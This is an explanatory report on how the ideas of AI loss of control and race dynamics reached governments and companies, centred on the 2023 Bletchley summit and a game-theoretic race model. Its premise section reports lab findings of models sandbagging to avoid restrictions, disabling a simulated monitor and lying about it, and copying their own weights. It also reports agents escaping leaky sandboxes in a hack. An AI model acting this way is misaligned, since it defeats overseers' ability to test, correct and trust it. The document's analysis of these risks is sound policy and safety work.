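# How policymakers and business leaders came to treat loss of control and race dynamics in AI

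## The two claims: losing control of AI, and racing to build it

Loss of control and race dynamics are two ideas about how the development of artificial intelligence (AI) could go badly. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Race dynamics are the pressure on rival companies or states to cut safety work, or to move faster, because they fear that a rival will develop the technology first. The two are connected because a developer in a hurry has less time to find out whether it can still correct what it has built. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists worked out both ideas, mostly in conversation with one another. Between 2023 and late 2026, the ideas reached heads of government, legislators, diplomats and chief executives, including those of the companies in the race.

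The debate concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and two kinds of AI that may come after it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

The worry about losing control of AI goes back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing cited the one time he raised the matter, in a piece published after his death, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency planning. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and leave human ability far behind. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems,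 so progress accelerates. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to that problem of control. In January 2017 researchers and executives met at Asilomar in California and drew up 23 principles for AI, one of which asks development teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. Well-known figures had therefore endorsed both claims in writing six years before the first government summit on the subject.

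### What counts as losing control

The definition above follows the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence for governments led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which described systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the definition to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Some events would meet the old wording but not the new one, because a path can be unclear and still turn out to be easy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is broader than either report. It covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", wording that appears beside the 2025 definition in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*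 (2025). A model that its operators could not switch off for an afternoon would seem to fall under the code but not under the 2026 definition.

Loss of control can also be active or passive. In active loss of control, the system's own behaviour defeats the people in charge, for example by evading monitoring or continuing to run after someone tries to shut it down. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI for more and more decisions until they no longer have control themselves, even if no system ever goes against an instruction. A board that approves whatever its model proposes has already lost some control in this way. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour doesn't address the passive kind, which depends on who makes the decisions and who still knows enough to object. In their chapter on the subject, Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for the active kind, and the political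 warnings of 2023 to 2026 mostly concern that kind too.

### The argument, premise by premise

People who worry about losing control of AI argue that AI systems will surpass humans in the abilities that matter for holding power, that the systems' goals may differ from ours, and that attempts to correct them may then fail.

The evidence for the first premise is largely a trend. AI agents are systems that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that the length of time these agents can work alone had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his co-author Nate Soares add that nothing limits AI to human ability, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Recursive self-improvement,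 if it comes, would shorten the time people have to notice.

The second premise concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of programming its goals directly, then examine the result. This can go wrong in at least two ways. First, the feedback may reward a stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human ratings of answers made AI systems better at convincing the raters that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, the training examples may fit several goals equally well. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place. The developers of frontier models face the same difficulty with far vaguer aims. In September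 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligent systems, as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports.

With ordinary products, the first two premises would be tolerable because the maker can find and fix the fault. The third premise is that this may stop working with AI. A system pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it if someone switches it off or changes the goal, so a capable system could resist correction without anything like hatred or ambition. Researchers have observed some of the relevant behavior in laboratories. Models now regularly recognize when they are being tested, and in some experiments they score lower than usual when told that a high score would bring restrictions. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled a simulated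 monitoring system and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights to a new server.

Bengio and colleagues cautioned that the models in these staged situations mostly failed in basic ways or got caught, and that no system at the time could combine such abilities over long periods in the real world. Loss of control also takes more than capability and propensity. People must deploy the system where it has the opportunity to cause harm, which depends on how critical the setting is, what channels the system has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has many more such opportunities than a customer-service chatbot. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, five months after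 the report came out, AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack hit real computers, but a break-in alone is not loss of control under the 2026 definition, which also requires that control be extremely costly or impossible to regain.

### Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent

The best-known estimate in this debate is from Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, but his figures have referred to different outcomes and timescales. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026). A year later he gave CNN the same range for AI taking over the world, a broader outcome that need not end in extinction,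 as Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI warns software engineering jobs may shrink sharply by 2026* reports. On 9 September 2026 a BBC presenter asked him about a chance above 10 per cent that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Hinton called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate", though the presenter had supplied both the figure and the timescale. The day before, as NDTV Profit notes, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade.

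NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that, in the same interview, Hinton said nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate of the risk, but that it would be "very foolish" to assume it is as low as 1 per cent. His view deserves weight as a judgement, by someone who knows the technology well, about how much ignorance should worry people, but he does not claim to have calculated the risk. According to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), he does not consider himself a doomer and still believes that AI could bring a bright future.

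Other estimates vary just as much. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who originated the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 per cent. In November he gave roughly even odds of a takeover, which he defines as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth in place of humans. The second figure assumes that the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. La Nouvelle Tribune rightly calls the projection subjective. That assumption is more informative than the number because it attributes much of the danger to the race.

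### What the sceptics answer

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and he disagrees with both. His most technical objection is to the first premise. He considers large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence because they learn to predict the next piece of a text and build no adequate picture of the physical world. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports him saying so in Paris in September 2026. If he is right, the danger is further off than Christiano thinks. But LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is trying to supply what these models lack, with an architecture meant to model the world and anticipate how it will change. Success would restore the first premise through a different kind of AI, but would have little bearing on the other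 two.

LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He argues that this wish comes from evolution and that engineers will build guardrails into AI systems, according to a summary in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. This is a good reply to films about vengeful robots but a weaker one to the argument above, which needs only a badly specified goal and the fact that a system cannot pursue it after a shutdown. It also assumes that the guardrails will work, which is the point in dispute. His third point is that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system can appear overnight. He made it in Seoul in October 2026, where he also called an AI takeover science fiction and said that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에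 반박*. Gradual progress does help if somebody uses the time to write and enforce the standards.

LeCun told Forlini that the agents in the Hugging Face hack did what OpenAI had asked them to do, and that the sandboxes (the closed environments meant to hold them) were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks such incidents are "totally preventable". He may well be right about the sandboxes, but an agent that does what it was told in a way its makers never intended is close to a textbook case of the second premise. A leaky sandbox is also an example of the permissive surroundings that Bengio and colleagues list as a condition for losing control. LeCun concludes that companies should hire better security engineers, though someone more worried would ask how well those engineers will do under a deadline.

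The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the fullest alternative to this whole picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they accept that its capabilities will probably increase without limit. But they deny that capability turns into power by itself, because people decide what a system can access. Those people have many tools besides alignment, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold, and the security rule that no person or machine gets more access than the task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on keeping capable systems from gaining power, which people who fear superintelligence have mostly given up on in favor of making powerful systems well-behaved.

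They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no measurement will settle it in advance. They also think that a system with no common sense would never be trusted with a consequential decision. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would fail its first trials, and its owners would redesign it. To their credit, they make predictions that could be proved wrong, namely that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

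The blogger oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that slow effects would not make AI normal, since a technology whose effects arrive slowly may still be unlike any before it. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) similarly objects that AI is far less knowable than electricity. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan, one of the leading sceptics, seems to foresee chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. He considers that future normal, though it would involve something like passive loss of control.

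Narayanan and Kapoor trust trials to weed out bad systems. The best-supported reply is that models that can tell a test from real use make trials less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that AI itself can help detect, and they may be right. They also locate the danger in deployment, whereas OpenAI's agents did their damage from inside what should have been a closed environment. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will keep withholding power from useful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a weakness in their own account here, writing that an arms race could be an exception to the usual pattern. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, thinks it will be, because profit and the contest between the United States and China would push aside the obstacles that slow a technology down.

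### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a mathematical model of why a developer that believes AI is dangerous would still cut safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of skill and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

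Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who builds the AI so long as it works, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*. Accepting defeat is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, which is the chance *s* that the leader's project works times the value 1 − *e* that the follower places on a rival's success. To overtake, the follower must make up for its lower skill by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, so a win is worth about *s* − *D*. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing first place,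 so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. This matches the formula in the paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it gives in or overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake. If *e* rises to 1, safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The technology and the skill of both teams are the same in both cases.

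| Enmity *e* | Safety with a lead of 0.1 | Safety with a lead of 0.2 | Safety with a lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The paper also gives formulas for the average chance of disaster over many possible races, with each team's skill set at random. If skill ranges from 0 to 1, so that the highest skill counts as much as dropping every precaution, two teams at *e* = 1 face a 67 per cent chance of disaster. Halving *e* lowers it to 42 per cent. With five teams at *e* = 1, the chance is 83 per cent.

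Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger can fall when teams know less. If the same two teams at *e* = 1 know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, the danger drops from 67 to 50 per cent. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and one that cannot see has less reason to. This complicates any treaty, because checking that a party is keeping an agreement tends to reveal how far its work has got. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

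None of these percentages is a forecast. The model assumes that disaster is possible and becomes more likely as precautions fall, so it builds on the loss-of-control argument but cannot support it. It also assumes that a single winner takes everything, that teams know exactly how safe they are, that *e* is the same for every team, and that each unit of safety gained means one unit of progress lost. The paper lists some possible refinements, including uncertainty about a rival's skill and a race that unfolds over time. Readers on the forum LessWrong, in a thread called *AI arms race*, proposed adding a government regulator and noted that a team needs some safety to have a product that works. Where that is true, safety slows a team less than the model assumes. In another respect, the model understates the danger, because its teams all believe in the disaster. An executive who thinks loss of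 control is science fiction will see no risk in dropping precautions.

### Companies and states

The "teams" in the model may be companies or countries, and the difference is large in practice because companies are subject to governments. Bengio and colleagues observe that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. But a law can impose the same delay on both. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulation has ended many races to the bottom, including those in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, by making companies pay for their own accidents. In self-driving cars, the careful company, Waymo, pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence and was set to close in 2025, and of Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. They give social media as a counterexample, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators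 were slow.

No regulator stands above states, so a government that imposes safety rules at home may fear that others will not do the same and will pull ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this must produce a race, because a country that adopts AI carelessly suffers most of the accidents itself. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants. The comparison with nuclear power works for a faulty hospital system but not for loss of control, where the harm would by definition spread beyond the people who caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis.

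People who accept that there is a race draw three different conclusions from it. One is to slow down together. Its advocates call for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, whether by one company alone or by agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026. In the model, this means lowering *e*, or agreeing to leave the point where each side's fear of the other keeps safety low. Armstrong and colleagues favoured remedies of this kind: trust between nations, shared discoveries, joint projects and mergers.

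Others conclude that the better side should win first. oliviahelens argues that this should be the United States and the West, because AI is too unusual to let adversaries steer it. The third conclusion is to hold the rival back, for instance by denying it advanced chips. The most extreme form of this view is the use of force. IBTimes Australia recalls that Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that data centres in countries that break limits on computing power should be destroyed by air strike, although he wanted the limits to apply to everyone.

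The last two conclusions both amount to a larger lead, *D*. In the model, a larger lead increases safety only if the leader uses it for safety and enmity, *e*, stays the same. Suppose that restrictions widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also embitter the rival, raising its *e* from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety then falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The follower's enmity is what matters here, because the leader cuts precautions to forestall the follower, and holding the follower back is unlikely to reduce that enmity.

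The same description of a race can thus support a treaty, a building programme or an embargo. Which of these a politician hears about depends on framing, which is how a speaker defines the problem, whom they blame and what they propose to do. A minister who learns from a briefing that the country is in an AI race may miss the original point, that racing makes everyone less safe.

### Mention, position and commitment

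On 11 November 2026, Hinton said he would pass Christiano's warning to a group of government leaders that Friday, "and we'll see how they react", according to La Nouvelle Tribune. This report uses three words to distinguish degrees of reaction at summits, in parliaments and in companies.

A mention names the risk, as when a head of government tells an audience that some experts fear losing control of AI, or when a communiqué includes the phrase in its preamble. In a position, the speaker says whether the risk is real or exaggerated and what ought to happen, as the signatories of the Asilomar principles did in 2017. A commitment means accepting a duty or a cost because of the risk, for example by passing a law that binds developers, setting a budget for testing, or holding back a product.

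The words "because of the risk" exclude many actions. A law against faked images is not a commitment on loss of control, even if the speeches that accompanied it mentioned that risk. A government that spends billions to win the race has accepted a cost, but not because it believes the warning. A voluntary promise counts, but less than a law, because whoever made it can usually take it back.

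## Bletchley Park, 2023: the risk reaches heads of government

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. His government had seemed relaxed about the subject in March, when its white paper on AI regulation described existential risk (risk to the survival of humanity) only as high impact and low probability.

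### Two open letters and a resignation

On 22 March, a week before the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the Asilomar meeting, published an open letter. Its signatories, among them Bengio and Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They combined the two claims about control and racing, describing the laboratories as caught in an "out-of-control race" and asking whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. None of the leading laboratories paused.

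On 1 May Hinton announced that he had left Google, saying he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. Later that month Congress held its first hearings on the new chatbots, and on 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. In it, hundreds of scientists and technology executives urged regulators to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a threat akin to a pandemic or nuclear war (ITPro Today, *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit*, 2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. Unlike the March letter, the statement did not mention a race or make a specific demand. Competitors could therefore sign it without promising to do anything differently, and politicians had to work out for themselves what the signatories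 wanted.

### Sunak and the laboratory chiefs

Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May. According to their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This was only a brief mention of existential threats, but the prime minister put his name to it two months after the white paper.

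TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account of the meeting. After polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI. According to two people who knew about the meeting, he asked why the three had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety published that statement six days after the meeting, so Sunak may have seen it in advance, or the two sources may have merged separate conversations. He also invited the three men to a summit in the autumn and got each to agree that British officials could test his company's latest models before release, an agreement no other government had.

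In June Sunak announced that Britain would get "early or priority access" to the companies' models, and his officials then had to work out what that meant. They asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because having them allows a much deeper examination than typing in questions. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. The officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, because some researchers feared that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to pass them. TIME concludes that the officials thought it more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to press them. They had little choice, because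 Britain had almost no legal power over the companies.

### Who advised the government, and who paid them

The testing fell to a taskforce that the government had set up that spring with an initial £100 million. It was originally meant to build up Britain's own AI capability. The emphasis on safety came with its chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned in the *Financial Times* in April that a race to "God-like AI" could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Hogarth was also an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the taskforce to avoid a conflict of interest, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He gave up a large potential gain, as Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion.

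Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research agency ARIA, advised the taskforce and prepared the summit as Sunak's representative. In June he spoke at an effective altruism conference in London. The movement began at Oxford to work out which charities do the most good, and by 2023 an influential part of it regarded AI as a leading threat to humanity's future. Clifford urged listeners who cared about AI safety to consider working in government. He also told them that talking up the apocalypse did not usually persuade policymakers. A government spokesperson said that Clifford was not part of the core movement.

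Donors from that movement had funded three of the four partner organisations that the taskforce announced in September. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.5 million to Christiano's Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team tested models for dangerous abilities. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's first researchers, had a $1 million Open Philanthropy grant for work on preventing extinction by out-of-control AI. The Alignment Research Center had received another $3.25 million from a fund set up by Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind. Tallinn's fund was also the main funder of a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. That July the think tank briefed Sunak's special advisers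 on a proposal, written with academics and staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, to license the most powerful models.

Critics called this regulatory capture and pointed out that licences could protect the companies already in the lead. The grants show that a small, closely connected circle had influence with the government, but not that money bought the policy. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that many of its grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who considers himself an effective altruist, said that groups like his had petitioned the government for years and were probably no better at it than before, but he thought the world had got worse. The success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is the simplest explanation of why ministers started to pay attention in 2023, though it doesn't explain why they turned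 to these advisers rather than to people who worked on bias or privacy.

### The discussion paper

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper written for the summit, contains the fullest official version of the argument. Its reviewers included Bengio and Christiano but also Narayanan, who considers catastrophic misalignment speculative. The reviewers commented on the paper but did not endorse it, and it was not government policy.

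The civil servants who wrote it covered both passive and active loss of control, and warned that the more an economy depends on AI, the more it will cost to return decisions to people. They listed early signs of abilities that AI systems could use to reduce human control. In one experiment they cited, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one view, and afterwards agreed with that view more often. But no system at the time could survive and copy itself on the internet unaided, and they called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

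The paper also directly addressed competition. Developers might enter a "race to the bottom" and spend too little on safety, and any developer that adopted strict standards alone could fall behind. The paper compared this to carbon emissions, where a company does not bear all the harm it causes, and described a similar problem among countries. This is close to the argument of Armstrong and colleagues, but now a government had published it, a week before hosting the other governments concerned.

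### What the Bletchley Declaration commits governments to

The organisers chose to focus the summit on two kinds of risk, misuse by bad actors and loss of control over advanced systems, according to *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that two weeks before the summit, Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The participants used the word "catastrophic" in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), affirming that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

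In the Declaration, the participants recognise that substantial risks may arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Later they encourage developers to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control". The Declaration does not contain the terms "loss of control", "existential" or "extinction". An issue of control could be a chatbot that ignores an instruction or a system that nobody can shut down. The participants do adopt the second premise of the researchers' argument, that a system's goals may differ from what people intend, and they add that nobody fully understands what these models can do. They do not include the third premise, that attempts to correct such a system may fail.

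The Declaration's promises are weak. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, including once in the sentence in which governments resolve to act. Companies at the frontier have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but no government undertakes to enforce it. The Declaration therefore mainly states a position, with small commitments to support a research network and to meet again in 2024.

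The Bletchley Declaration contains nothing about competition between companies or between states. The participants come closest when they give "the acceleration of investment in technology" as a reason for urgency, without saying what drives it. They also ask one another to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach. British officials had described a race to the bottom in October, but they evidently did not get it into a text that the US and Chinese governments both had to accept. Neither government would probably have wanted to endorse a statement that its own AI programme was part of the danger, but this is a guess, because the negotiations were private.

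Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Declaration, as did the European Union (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). New Zealand joined a year later. China's agreement mattered most, because a country that fears being overtaken has little reason to slow down under an agreement that excludes its closest rival. Rappler called the summit a rare point of cooperation between powers at odds. The invitation to China was controversial in Britain, but Gill judges in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak withstood the criticism, and notes that Musk called China's involvement "essential". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired one of the sessions.

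On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta endorsed the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on how governments and AI developers should work together. China had acknowledged the risk but did not join this testing arrangement.

### The session on loss of control

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the session on losing control of frontier AI. Her summary appears in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which the UK government published as chair of the summit and not as its own policy. The participants thought that existing systems were fairly easy to control because they relied on human prompts and generally failed at long plans. They did not know whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially escaped human oversight, and they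 saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models.

They then went further than the Declaration. Teo's summary says that tighter restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", "may" be suitable, so that people could benefit from existing AI while safety research continued. The open letter had called for a pause seven months earlier, and now a document that a minister had helped to write included the idea as a possibility. The participants saw that such a measure would depend on whether governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round it. In another session, scientists asked for AI systems to have off switches that nobody could remove.

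### Kamala Harris's question

On the first day of the summit, US vice-president Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London, published by the White House as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She accepted that AI might endanger "the very existence of humanity" and said that this demanded global action. She also described an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition. "Is that not existential for him?" she asked about the elderly man, and she repeated the question for the others. She wanted a definition of AI safety that covered "the full spectrum" of risk.

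Sunak used "existential" for a risk that could end humanity, while she used it for one that could ruin someone's life. A wrongful arrest is not evidence for or against the risk of extinction. But she was also asking who gets protection first, which is a proper question for a politician. The framing also affects the remedy. Someone worried about the health plan will want courts and regulators to enforce existing law, while someone worried about extinction will want experts to test the next model.

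Harris's examples of threats to humanity were cyberattacks and biological weapons, both of which involve people misusing AI. She did not mention AI escaping human control. She came closer to discussing race dynamics when she said that, without regulation, some technology companies put profit before the safety of communities. Her framing also had support inside the summit, where participants in a session chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford concluded that AI systems already in use were an "existential threat" to democracy and human rights.

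### Safety institutes and a scientific report

Sunak claimed that the summit's agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" and showed the will and the capability "to control this technology", as Kinnard (2023) reported for the Associated Press. The results were more modest, though some have lasted.

Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and Harris announced an American one in her speech. According to TIME, the British institute had £100 million, around ten times the American budget. Its staff tested whether models could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks and whether they could escape their makers' control. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. Other governments followed, and a year after the summit the AI Safety Institute counted ten such bodies in an international network.

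The summit also led to a scientific report on frontier AI, with Bengio in charge. According to the UK government's chair's statement, a group of leading academics would help him and a panel of experts from the participating countries would advise. This decision led to the *International AI Safety Report* and its 2026 successor, both of which define loss of control.

The institute's budget is a full commitment, since a government spent money because of the risk. The companies' commitments have proved weaker. Nine companies agreed to share access for testing before release, according to a profile of Clifford in TIME, but no law required them to do it. By 2026 the institute still had no regulatory power and received no information about how companies trained their top models, The Star reports. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been one of the three men at Sunak's table. In September 2026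 his company declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many researchers and campaigners thought Sunak had chosen the wrong subject. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. Marsh made this case in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which tracks harmful automated decisions about welfare payments and credit scores. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called the focus on existential risk a "really dangerous distraction" from regulating existing AI. She added that talk of future models gives the companies building them a reason to take part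 in policy discussions.

*Big bang, low bar* answers *Nature* with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the discussion crowds out other concerns. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

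The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be, though not all the experiments included all three questions.

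The headlines about existential risk increased concern about it. On a five-point scale, participants who saw them rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first study and 0.25 points higher in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and showed no clear change in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

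In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the *P* value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each person in that study rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind. The third study, which was larger and had everyone rate all the statements, found no such effect. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair, but their experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage. When the University of Zurich announced the finding, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

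We can learn much less about ministers from the experiments. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, because a high rating for one doesn't require a lower rating for the other. A minister has a limited number of officials, a limited budget and two days of summit to fill, so whatever goes to one subject is unavailable for another. Ministers also hear from advisers and chief executives for months. If extinction talk distracts a government, the signs will be in its agendas and spending, and researchers can't test for that effect with a randomized experiment.

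The available evidence of that kind is mixed. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the summit moved long-term risks to the forefront of the AI safety discussion. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 the British government announced that its institute, by then turning from "safety" to "security", would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". That looks like the outcome the critics had feared, but ministers justified it on grounds of national security and economic growth, and Hogarth insisted that security had been the institute's focus from the start. The Biden administration pursued both subjects in the week of the summit. Harris announced in her speech that developers would have to give the government their safety test results and that a national programme would collect reports of unsafe AI in hospitals.

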